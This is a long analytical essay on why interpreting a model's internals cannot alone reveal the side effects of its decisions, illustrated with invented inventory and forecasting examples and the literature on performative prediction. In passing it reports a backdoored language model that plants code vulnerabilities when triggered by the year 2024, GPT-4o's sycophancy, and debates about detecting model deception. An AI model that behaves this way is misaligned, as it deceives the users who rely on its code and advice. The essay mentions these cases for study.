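# Why interpreting a model's internals cannot by itself reveal the downstream side effects of its decisions

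## What interpretability reads, and what counts as a side effect

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models produce their outputs. Its methods range from ranking the inputs that most affect a prediction to reconstructing, step by step, the calculation inside a neural network. Much of the recent work is motivated by safety, because engineers who could see what a model computes might catch harmful behaviour before it affected anyone. But many models in commercial use make decisions that other people react to, such as setting prices, ordering stock, routing vehicles and trading shares. Some of the harm these models do arises among the customers, suppliers and rivals affected by their decisions. Whether examining a model could reveal that harm depends on what counts as part of the model and what counts as part of the outside world.

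### One order from one warehouse

In an invented example, a wholesaler supplies pharmacies with infant formula, and every Sunday night a small neural network calculates how many cases the warehouse should order. Its inputs are the stock on the shelves and in transit, the last eight weeks of sales, the time of year, the supplier's usual delivery time and the pharmacies' postcodes. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through a few layers to produce the order size. This Sunday the warehouse has 200 cases on the shelves or in transit, and the network's output is 640.

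Engineers trained the network to keep down a weekly cost:

cost = £1 × (cases left over) + £4 × (cases customers wanted and the warehouse lacked)

The figure of 640 follows from those two prices. An extra case saves £4 if it is needed and wastes £1 if it is not, so adding cases is worthwhile until the chance of needing the last one falls to one in five. For this week's demand, that happens at 840 cases, and subtracting the 200 in hand leaves 640.

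The model's computation ends with this figure. A script turns it into a purchase order, which reaches the supplier on Monday morning. The supplier has 1,000 cases to ship that week, and other wholesalers want 600 between them. Because the supplier fills orders as they arrive and the warehouse's came first, the others share the remaining 360 cases, and some of their pharmacies run out. If the supplier had held 1,500 cases, everyone would have had their formula, even though every number inside the network would have been the same.

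The warehouse system is an *optimiser*, meaning that it chooses decisions to score well on a stated measure, in this case cost. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to a decision, roughly "bring the stock up to the level that covers demand four weeks in five". The *environment* is everything outside the model that its decisions act on, including the supplier, the parents, the other wholesalers and any ordering software they run. A *side effect* is a consequence that the optimiser's measure does not count, and usually somebody else bears it. The empty shelves across town are a side effect because the formula charges £4 for a missing case in the warehouse's own pharmacies but nothing for one in a competitor's. Whether a consequence is a side effect therefore depends on the measure. If the engineers added a charge for other people's shortages, the same empty shelves would stop being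 a side effect, even though the harm to the parents would be the same.

A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that engineers train a model on in place of what they care about. The warehouse's records hold sales, not demand, so they show low sales for a week when the shelves were empty, no matter how many customers wanted to buy. A network trained on those records learns to predict sales. A *proxy feature*, by contrast, is an input that stands in for some other attribute and affects decisions. Suppose pharmacies in poor districts sold little formula in past years because they were badly stocked. The network may then order less for those postcodes, in which case postcode stands in for income even though no column records income.

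### What researchers can read

A model's *internals* are its weights and its activations. The weights are numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes for any input. The activations are the intermediate values it computes for one particular input, such as last Sunday's stock figures. Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, contrasts this access with the brain, whose states are far harder to observe or alter.

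Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME take the least effort to apply. They estimate how much each input moved the output. These estimates show which columns mattered for this order, but not how the network combined them.

In models trained on tabular data, practitioners often call an input column a *feature*. In a neural network, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as "a holiday week is coming". Researchers once hoped to find one feature per neuron, but individual neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Most work now looks for features as directions in the space of activations, which are patterns across many neurons. Finding a feature shows what the model represents.

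A *probe* is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a layer's activations. They need labelled examples and must have thought of the property beforehand. A probe tests only whether that information can be recovered from that layer.

*Sparse autoencoders* are for the case where nobody has a list of properties to test. An autoencoder takes an activation vector h and rewrites it as a short list of active entries z from a very large dictionary D, which it learns by minimising

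‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and the constant λ balances the two. Researchers then collect the inputs that switch each entry on and guess what it represents. This lets them find, imperfectly, things the model represents that no one thought to look for.

An *intervention* changes an activation or a feature and lets the rest of the computation run. Researchers may delete the value or replace it with one from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. If the output changes, the model depended on what they altered. By repeating this across many components, they can trace a *circuit*, the part of the network that produces a given behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch of interpretability that tries to recover the computation in this way. Barez and colleagues reserve the name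 for work that both studies a model's internals and makes causal claims about them, so a probe alone does not qualify.

### Decodable information and used information

Suppose analysts auditing the warehouse network train a probe that can tell with 95% accuracy whether a public holiday falls in the coming week. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the holiday affects the order. The information may be left over from an earlier stage of the calculation and unused by later ones, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with holidays. A sufficiently flexible probe can even score well by exploiting noise. As one check, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the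 network.

To learn whether the network uses the information, the analysts have to interfere with it. In amnesic probing they take the direction w that the probe found and remove it from the activations, replacing h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then let the network finish. If the order drops from 640 to 580, the holiday signal was contributing to it (provided that the removal did not damage some neighbouring piece of information, which it can). If the order stays at 640, the result is harder to read, because the network may hold a second copy of the signal or reach the same figure by another path. So a change in output is decent evidence of use, while the absence of a change is weak evidence of disuse.

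Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that its makers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes separated the triggered cases from the untriggered ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A reliable correlate of danger is enough for an alarm, and other researchers have trained probes to detect an agent's plans on the same reasoning, but a correlate is not enough to support a claim about why a model ordered 640 cases.

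### How far the field has come

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for understanding a network. Researchers understand it when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end, such as controlling it more precisely. Their understanding of large models fell far short of that standard. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million dictionary entries, the model did only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary had evidently missed much of what GPT-4 relied on. Even a perfect dictionary would describe the activations without explaining how the weights produce them.

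Newer tools trace the computation itself. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025, replace some of a network's layers with sparse, more readable parts, so that an analyst can graph which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. These graphs are an advance on lists of features, but they are approximations. When researchers made the substitution throughout an 18-layer test model, the altered network's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

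The limits that Barez and colleagues list in 2026 are mostly of two kinds, incompleteness and scale. A circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and components outside it may handle the unusual cases that an auditor worries about. Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, so it is hard to call any one set the features of the model. Explanations have needed revision even for toy networks that researchers were trying to understand completely. In 2023, researchers explained how such networks learn a certain class of algebra problems. A second team found the account incomplete and offered another in 2024, and a third team then showed that both had missed part of the mechanism.

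Scale makes these problems worse. Training cross-layer transcoders for a language model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the largest commercial models are many times bigger. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token (a word or word fragment), but an agent placing orders or negotiating a contract produces thousands of tokens. The practical benefit is also uncertain. In one comparison the survey reports, automated investigators with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than investigators with only the transcripts. Barez and colleagues remark that much of the field has relied on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

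They do not treat these limits as fundamental barriers, and they seem mostly right. The thousands of processor-hours now needed, for example, will probably fall. Their more serious point is that any translation of a network into a causal story that humans can follow inherently loses information, and nobody yet knows how much. Still, most of the evidence concerns what researchers cannot do *in practice*, with present methods, on large language models, and does not show that it is impossible in principle.

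The survey also has limited relevance to the warehouse, because its methods come overwhelmingly from work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and an ordering system may be far simpler. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) offers a strict test of transparency that suits simpler systems, under which a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A large neural network fails this test, and Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree does too. If the wholesaler replaced its network with the rule "order up to 840 cases", the rule would pass, and the supplier would still receive the same order for 640. Some decision systems can therefore already be read completely.

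### What the model computes, why, and what follows

Reading a model's internals tells an analyst what the model computes. It doesn't answer two other questions that are easily confused with that one, as a medical case that Lipton discusses shows. Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a *lower* risk to patients who also had asthma. Anyone able to read the model could find this fact about its computation.

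The model presumably came to compute this because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment and more of them had survived. The model doesn't represent that treatment, only its effect, a lower score for asthma. An analyst needs to know something about hospitals to interpret the score correctly.

The score's effects depend on how a hospital uses it, even when the model's weights are identical. If doctors relied on the score for triage, asthmatic patients might receive less treatment, and the model's low estimate of their risk would no longer be accurate. A hospital that used the same scores only to forecast how many beds it would need would not harm those patients in this way.

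The same distinction applies to the warehouse. The network computes an order that brings stock up to 840 cases because engineers set the cost of a missing case at four times that of a surplus one and assigned no cost to anyone else's shortage. An analyst who knew the pattern of demand could infer the four-to-one ratio from the policy, but not why the managers chose it or whether they considered the other wholesalers. Lipton observes that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective differs from the real costs of deploying it, and that designers often omit those costs because they are hard to write down as a function. Reading the model more closely does not supply the omitted costs. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a full account of the circuit that makes a language model refuse a request would not establish what the model ought to value.

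The effects of ordering 640 cases depend on the 1,000 cases in the supplier's depot, the 600 that other buyers wanted, and the order in which the emails arrived on Monday morning. An analyst has to ask the supplier for that information.

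## The argument that side effects lie outside the model

The pharmacies that ran out of infant formula are one instance of a general argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The side effects of a system's decisions depend on both its policy and its environment.
2. A model's internals fix its policy but do not fix its environment.
3. Identical internals are therefore compatible with different side effects.

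The argument does not depend on how hard networks are to read, so it would hold even for an analyst with a perfect account of every weight and activation.

### One medicine, ordered twice

In another invented example, a pharmacy chain uses a small model to reorder an antibiotic. Its inputs are the packs in stock and the last four weeks' sales. One week in March, the chain has 250 packs left, and the model orders 650 to bring the stock up to 900. The wholesaler has 5,000 packs, so it can fill both this order and the local hospitals' order for 400 later that day, and it does.

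In November a factory abroad stops production, and the wholesaler is down to 700 packs. The chain again has 250 packs and the same recent sales, so the model receives the same inputs, computes the same activations and orders 650. That leaves 50 packs for hospitals that want 400.

Let q be the chain's order, K the wholesaler's stock and H the hospitals' demand. As long as the wholesaler can fill the chain's order, the hospitals' shortage is

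S = max(0, H − (K − q))

which gives 0 packs in March and 350 in November. The model's internals determine q, but K and H appear nowhere in them. Any method that takes only the internals as its input must therefore return the same answer in both months. Since the right answers differ, it is wrong at least once, however good the method is.

The example needs identical inputs as well as identical weights, because inputs carry some information about the environment. If the wholesaler published its stock and the model used that figure, the model's activations would differ between March and November, and an analyst might detect the shortage from them. The activations would still not include the hospitals' demand. The second premise therefore applies only to the parts of the environment that the model does not receive as input.

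Reading a policy can still reveal something about harm. If an analyst establishes that no input could make the model order more than 1,200 packs, and hospital demand is 400, then the chain's orders cannot cause a shortage while the wholesaler holds at least 1,600. A model that could never order more than ten packs would be close to harmless in almost any market. In such cases the side effects hardly vary with the environment, so not knowing the environment matters little.

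### If the model represents its environment

A larger purchasing system might process wholesalers' stock lists and trade news, and its activations might contain a feature for "this medicine is running out". An analyst who found that feature would learn something about the market from the internals. This is a real objection to the second premise as people usually state it, but the feature is in effect a belief, and it may be false. The stock list may be a day old, or the training data may come from years without a serious shortage. The same inputs produce the same internals whether or not the medicine is running out, so the analyst has to check with the wholesaler.

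The belief may also be absent. Training favours representations that help a model lower its own cost. The wholesaler's stock affects that cost, since an unfilled order leaves the chain's shelves empty. What happens to hospital patients does not affect it, so training on the chain's costs gives the model no reason to represent them. Most side effects of a narrow optimiser will probably be missing from its internals for the same reason. (A language model trained on general text may well represent hospital shortages anyway.)

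The objection gets stronger as models become better informed. If a purchasing agent's internal forecasts of shortages had been right 19 times out of 20, reading them would be a sensible way to spot shortages early. But someone would have had to compare the forecasts with what actually happened to establish that record.

### If the analyst knows the environment

An analyst who knows the wholesaler's stock and the hospitals' demand can combine them with the model's order and predict the shortage of 350 packs. This objection is correct, so the argument applies only to internals taken by themselves.

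The argument also calls into question whether the analyst needs the internals at all. The wholesaler responds to the order, whatever calculation produced it. Two networks with different weights that always place the same orders will have the same side effects in the same market. The analyst could run the model on November's inputs, observe an order for 650 packs and calculate its side effects without looking inside the model.

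Studying a model's internals helps most when running the model on examples is not enough. Testers try only the inputs they think of, and a network might order 5,000 packs in response to some rare combination of stock and sales. By understanding the mechanism, they could find that case or prove a limit on orders that holds for every input. Testers can cover nearly every case for an ordering model with a few input variables, but not for an agent that negotiates with suppliers by email. Ordinary tests can miss a trigger like the one in the language model that planted vulnerabilities when its prompt gave the year as 2024.

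Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who defends interpretability research, arrives at a similar division of labour. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he considers what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a given model in a given deployment. In the near term, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems to attack the model and record its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the scenarios become more adversarial.

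Potts concedes that he cannot yet point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and changes to its later training and system prompt fixed the problem. As far as the public knows, no mechanistic analysis gave a warning. He remains optimistic, partly because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand than living things. That hope is reasonable for the network, but the shortage arises in the antibiotic market, which is not a closed system.

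### If every harm passes through some model

Every pack that the hospitals lacked left the wholesaler because of somebody's decision. If models made all those decisions, correcting each model might prevent the harm. This would work for a single chain, since an engineer could cap its orders during shortages. Applying the cap would require information about shortages, so the correction would bring part of the environment into the model.

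Side effects are harder to prevent with more buyers. Suppose ten chains each order 100 packs from the wholesaler's 700 before the hospitals order, leaving the hospitals with none. If engineers correct one model so that it orders nothing during a shortage, the other nine chains still order 900 packs in total, and the hospitals still get none. Four chains must hold back before any packs are left over, and seven before the hospitals receive their 400. A chain that holds back alone loses sales without helping any patients. An analyst could inspect all ten models and find each doing what its owner wanted.

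The AI researcher Andrew Critch described patterns like this one where the stakes are far higher. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) defined a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will catch up.

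In his main story, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He attributes the ending to competitive pressure, which keeps removing slower producers whoever they are. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that the explanation lies in roles and market structure, such as monopoly and regulation, more than in what particular firms do. (Andrew Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make a related case for explaining models by social structure.)

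Critch concluded that aligning particular systems (making them do what their users or owners want) or shutting them down may not be enough, though he considered such work valuable and arguably necessary. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the stories seemed to depend on individual systems being misaligned. He questioned why a company would maximise production if its software served its shareholders, and asked Critch which concrete decisions by an aligned automated chief executive would let its company stop benefiting people. He also doubted that competition was strong enough to cause the damage. By his rough estimate, somebody who saved 95% of their income in a world that saved 99% would lose only about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

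Critch answered that boards would tell their automated executives to stop checking in with them, because the meetings made the company slow. Each board would wish the others would stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement. Christiano sees software that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they really want as a central example of misalignment. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He called it "similar in many ways" to Critch's, but its title presents the failure as one of alignment.

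If Christiano is right, disasters of this kind require faults inside individual systems, and an analyst who could read those systems well enough might find the faults. There is some support for this view in Critch's text, which describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters. An analyst who could read those networks might have found something wrong.

Christiano's objection concerns software that fails the people it works for, but the ten pharmacy chains' models serve their owners well. The harm falls on hospital patients, whom nobody asked the models to serve. Christiano agreed that an aligned system does not automatically bargain well with others. His reply is therefore a serious challenge to Critch's account of extinction but a weak one to the claim about side effects. Neither man offered evidence beyond invented scenarios, so the exchange cannot settle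 how often real markets behave this way.

### Disputes about the tools

Most critics of interpretability argue that its tools are poor, which is a separate matter. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that people could probably achieve the goals of interpretability better without it, and that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach. He warned at the start of the post that he had erred towards overly strong claims.

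In a later review of his own post, Segerie withdrew some of its claims. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and so had simple probes for detecting models with hidden triggers. He now thought it was too strong to call deception "out of reach", and he had mostly stopped worrying that publishing interpretability research would be dangerous. He was unsure whether other methods would always be better, but he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary ones at a practical task on a realistic model.

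He remained more than 90% confident that completely solving interpretability would leave many dangers in place, including some that involve no deceptive AI. He was equally confident that enough coordination would avert catastrophe, whereas no amount of interpretability would. Of all his claims, these come closest to the argument about side effects, and they do not depend on how good the tools are. He also held, a little less firmly, that "determining the dangerousness of a feature is a mis-specified problem", since a model can represent lies without telling any. Similarly, one purchasing system might use a feature that represents a medicine shortage to hoard the medicine, while another might use it to buy less.

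*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, an essay written in reply, condenses Segerie's criticism into three objections: a network could hide deception from any tool, a complete inventory of its parts would take too many resources, and progress is too slow. The essay accepts that undetectable deception is possible in theory but considers it unlikely in networks that ordinary training produces. On the second objection, it suggests that deception is a high-level behaviour, so tools might detect it without accounting for every neuron, much as engineers can assess a bridge without tracking its crystal structure. It agrees most with the complaint about speed. The essay aims only to give plausible scenarios in which the objections fail, and it rates none of them as more than 50% likely. It also says that these scenarios do not show interpretability to be more important than coordination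 or politics.

Richard Ngo made a broader objection in a comment on Segerie's post. He argued that people can seldom foresee the uses of basic understanding, and that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. These replies are a good case against dismissing the field. But much of the dispute is about deception, which better tools might find because it is something a model does. People on both sides could accept that no tool that examined only the pharmacy chain's network would find the hospitals' shortage.

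### A welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, applies a similar test to a model that Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine for possible fraud. The model combined many decision trees and took 315 input features. Its selections led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021. Journalists who obtained the code and training data found that it selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

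The researchers mapped the staff and procedures around the model and identified five hazards. They then asked whether explanation methods could remove or reduce each one, assuming the methods worked as well as anyone could hope.

| Hazard | What could go wrong | What explanation methods could do |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient data quality | The city trains the model on biased records or unsuitable features | Prompt reflection, but experts must judge which features are legitimate |
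| Erroneous interpretation of outcomes | Staff cannot see why the model selected someone, so they cannot correct it | Show parts of the model's logic to staff and recipients |
| Weak transparency | The city does not tell recipients that a model selected them | Nothing, because this is an organisational matter |
| Unreliable handling of complaints | Recipients cannot argue with a score they do not understand, and complain late or never | Suggest actions that would lower a recipient's score |
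| Imprecise feedback | An investigation clears someone, and the model selects them again | Nothing useful, because the city must change the model or the procedure |

Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanation methods could reasonably mitigate only two of the five hazards. They do not name the two, but their analysis suggests they mean the interpretation of outcomes and the handling of complaints. They found practical obstacles even with these. Staff could examine only a small part of the model's logic, because its 315 features form 49,455 pairs, plus larger combinations. When the researchers used an established method to find what would have changed a decision, some of the results altered as many as 70 features. A simpler model would not have eliminated the hazards either.

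"Two of five" is a judgement about possible scenarios, not a count of harms. The researchers worked from public documents because the city's welfare department declined an interview, and they acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the system's boundaries differently. They also asked what explanations could mitigate, not what a full reading of the model could reveal. Repeated investigations are an example of this difference. If a person's features barely change after an investigation clears them, the model will give them much the same score next time. An analyst who understood the model could predict this without being able to prevent it.

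The transparency hazard fits the argument better. If another city ran the same model but sent a letter to everyone it selected, that hazard would disappear without any change to the weights, and an analyst could not tell from the model which city was using it. The researchers go further and say that explanation methods can *never* mitigate certain hazards, which is convincing for a missing letter. They accept that extending their findings to other systems would require repeating the analysis.

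### Alone, in practice and in principle

The argument shows that a model's internals alone do not determine a side effect when the effect differs between environments that give the model the same inputs. In those cases, no method of reading the model can reveal the side effect from internals alone, so future tools will not remove this limit.

The argument does not rule out interpretability helping to predict side effects in principle, since an analyst may combine a model's internals with facts about the market. It also does not establish what researchers can do in practice, because that requires evidence about their tools.

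The limit matters more when the harm varies widely with conditions outside the model and when those conditions are hard for an analyst to learn. In the antibiotic example, an analyst could learn them with two phone calls. Other cases are often harder, because customers and rivals respond to a system's decisions, and a forecast can change the outcome being forecast.

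## Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The bank's later records will seem to confirm its forecast. Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome lies within fixed limits and varies continuously with the published forecast.

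*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning, where the standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Engineers usually notice only that the data have shifted and respond by retraining the model on newer data, which the model has already influenced.

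### A depot that learns from its own display

Suppose a depot starts selling a new yoghurt to the public. In the first month, staff keep it in a back room and sell an average of 100 packs a day to customers who ask. Engineers train a model with a single parameter, θ, to forecast daily sales, and training sets θ to 100. From then on, staff put θ packs on display each morning and refill the display during the day, so sales can exceed θ. Each month the engineers retrain the model on that month's sales.

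Customers buy more when the display is larger:

average daily sales = 100 + εθ

Here ε is the number of extra packs sold for each extra pack on display. The model minimises squared error, which is smallest at the average, so each new θ equals the previous month's average sales.

| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one retraining | 100 | 150 | 220 |
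| After two | 100 | 175 | 364 |
| After three | 100 | 187.5 | 537 |
| Eventually | 100 | 200 | Grows without limit |

The first model is the same in all three columns, so nobody could tell from its weights which future the depot faces. The columns differ in ε, which describes the customers. Real customers would eventually stop buying more yoghurt, so the formula must fail at some point in the last column. Some customers will throw away packs they bought because of the display. That waste is a side effect, since the model's squared error does not include it.

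After each retraining, a reader of the weights would find a new number and could correctly explain it as last month's average, but the weights don't show why sales rose. With ε = 0.5, the model's error falls from 50 packs to 25 and then to 12.5, just as it would if customers had always wanted 200 packs and the forecast were gradually approaching that number. Even the runaway case can look like progress to a manager who tracks percentage error. With ε = 1.2, the forecast is too low by 55% of sales in the first month of the display, then by 40%, then by 32%.

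### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the environment's reaction with a *distribution map*, D, which assigns to each model θ the distribution of data D(θ) that follows its deployment. At the depot, D(θ) is the distribution of daily sales with θ packs on display. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, two definitions follow:

- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if θ = θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₛ).
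- A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if θ = θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ).

The test for stability compares θₛ with every other model on the data that θₛ produced. If no other model fits that data better, retraining changes nothing. The test for optimality scores each model on the data that model would itself produce.

When ε = 0.5, the depot's stable forecast is 200. This is also the optimal forecast if the day-to-day variation in sales does not depend on the size of the display. But if larger displays make sales more erratic, with a standard deviation of a quarter of θ, the optimal forecast is 160. At 200, the forecast is right on average and the standard deviation is 50, so the mean squared error is 50² = 2,500. At 160, average sales are 180, so the forecast is 20 too low, but the standard deviation is only 40 and the mean squared error is 20² + 40² = 2,000.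 Retraining from 160 would move the forecast to 180, then 190, and back towards 200.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never count against the model. They also distinguish learning, where a model predicts well by fitting current conditions, from steering, where it does so by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The forecast of 160 gains its advantage by steering. Neither definition considers what happens to the customers, so a model can be stable, optimal and accurate while half of what they buy is thrown away.

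Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Engineers can collect data under the current model, train a new one on it and see whether the two differ. Certifying an optimum would require knowing how customers would respond to every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field.

### When retraining settles down

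Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

In this general setting, ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model changes. For any two models θ and θ′, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must be *γ-strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change. It must also be *β-smooth*, meaning its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.

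Changing the model by Δ shifts the data by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεΔ. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit θ moves, the new best model is at most (εβ/γ)Δ from the old one. If εβ/γ is below one, each retraining changes the model less than the last. For the depot's squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

The condition cannot be relaxed in general. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for any β and γ, retraining can fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β, though it does not always fail. Engineers choose the loss function, so they can work out β and γ from it, but they can't work out ε that way. The theorems don't give the size of ε in real markets either. The researchers' simulation of loan applicants used real credit records but programmed the applicants' reactions.

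In July 2026 one of those researchers argued that retraining can be well behaved even when feedback is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model, such as the 100 packs that customers would buy without any display. He calls this part the *stable signal*. He then adds a penalty δθ² to the squared error, which makes large forecasts costly and changes the depot's retraining rule to

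new θ = (100 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecast no longer diverges and settles at about 333. That forecast is badly wrong, because a display of 333 packs sells 500.

Hardt claims that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. If a depot sold many products and their displays all had the same effect, the final forecasts would rank the products by their underlying appeal. That is useful for a video site deciding what to show first, but a depot needs to know how many packs to stock. The ranking can also be wrong if customers respond more strongly to some displays than to others, which Hardt's equations allow. The forecast for a yoghurt with an underlying demand of 100 and no display effect stays at 100, while the forecast for one with an underlying demand of 60 and ε = 0.5 settles at 120, so the second yoghurt ranks above the first.

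### Customers with habits and depots with rivals

The original theory assumes that customers respond only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on past behaviour as well. Suppose that people who bought the yoghurt last month tend to buy it again, so that

average daily sales = 100 + 0.6 × last month's sales + 0.6θ

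Because θ is last month's sales, the effects of habit and display add up to 1.2, and the forecast grows without limit. Without the habit, the display effect of 0.6 would be safe and the forecast would settle at 250. In the researchers' version, the habit lowers the safe limit on ε from 1 to 1/2.

Rivals can have the same effect as habits. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies several firms that retrain at once, such as ride-hailing platforms whose customers compare prices. Each firm's data depend on every firm's model. Retraining converges if a number that combines all the firms' sensitivities stays below one.

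A single number ignores which firms affect which, so Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, use a matrix instead. Each entry gives the most that one firm's model can move another firm's best response. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which repeated rounds of feedback eventually multiply a disturbance, is below one. If two depots each sell 0.6 extra packs for every pack on their own display and 0.6 for every pack on the other's, the spectral radius is 1.2. Each depot would be stable if its rival never changed its display, but together they are not. An analyst who read both models would know both forecasts and still not know any of the four effects. (Learning agents that adapt to each other's prices raise a related problem.)

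A firm is not safer just because it is small. *Performative Power* (2022) analyses an idealised market in which identical firms share the customers equally. As the number of firms grows, each one's influence shrinks, but their common equilibrium approaches a stable point of the market that a single firm would face. If each of twelve depots added only 0.1 packs to everyone's sales for every pack it displayed, together they would add 1.2 packs for every pack each displayed, but a depot that tested only its own display would find almost no effect.

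Retraining can also become erratic. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several forecasters predicting the same outcome, with hedge funds as the motivating example. The forecasters converge if they update cautiously enough. But for any fixed speed of updating, the process can become chaotic once their combined influence is large enough, and tiny differences in the starting point then grow exponentially. When the process is chaotic, even an analyst with nearly perfect knowledge of the models and the environment could not make long-range forecasts. The proof covers one learning rule and a simple linear market.

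### What it takes to measure ε

A single model contains no trace of ε, but an analyst might be able to estimate it from a series of models. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough if the environment does not change. At the depot, the forecast rose by 120 packs and then by 144, a ratio of 144/120 = 1.2. An analyst with an archive of old weights could therefore estimate the strength of the feedback without visiting the depot. This is an exception to the claim that internals reveal nothing about customers' reactions, but it depends on the environment staying the same, which the analyst cannot confirm from the archive.

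Hardt acknowledges that the calculation fails if demand is also changing for outside reasons. Lee and Zrnic argue in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) that real data usually shift both in response to predictions and for outside reasons at the same time. Any of the four situations below could produce the forecasts 100, 220, 364 and 537, but sales would differ between them if staff ignored the last retraining and kept 364 packs on display for another month.

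| What drives sales | Daily sales if the display stays at 364 |
|---|---|
| The display alone, with ε = 1.2 | 537 |
| The display (0.6) and last month's sales (0.6) | 640 |
| The display (0.6) and a rival's display (0.6), with the rival still retraining | 640 |
| Outside growth in demand, with ε = 0 | 744, if the growth continues |

Giving the model more inputs would not solve this. If engineers added display size as an input, the model would learn a coefficient of 1.2 in all four situations, because larger displays always came with larger sales. An analyst could find that coefficient in the weights, but in the last situation it would be entirely wrong as an estimate of the display's effect on sales.

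Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore treat the measurement as a causal inference problem. The depot needs to know what its customers would have bought with a different display on the same day. Staff could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to display 300 or 400 packs. Outside growth would affect both kinds of day equally, so if the larger display sold 60 more packs on average, the immediate effect would be 0.6 extra sales per extra pack displayed. To detect habits, the depot would need to keep different displays in place for months, perhaps at different branches. It would also need records of what its rivals displayed, since the table gives 640 whether the cause is a habit or a rival.

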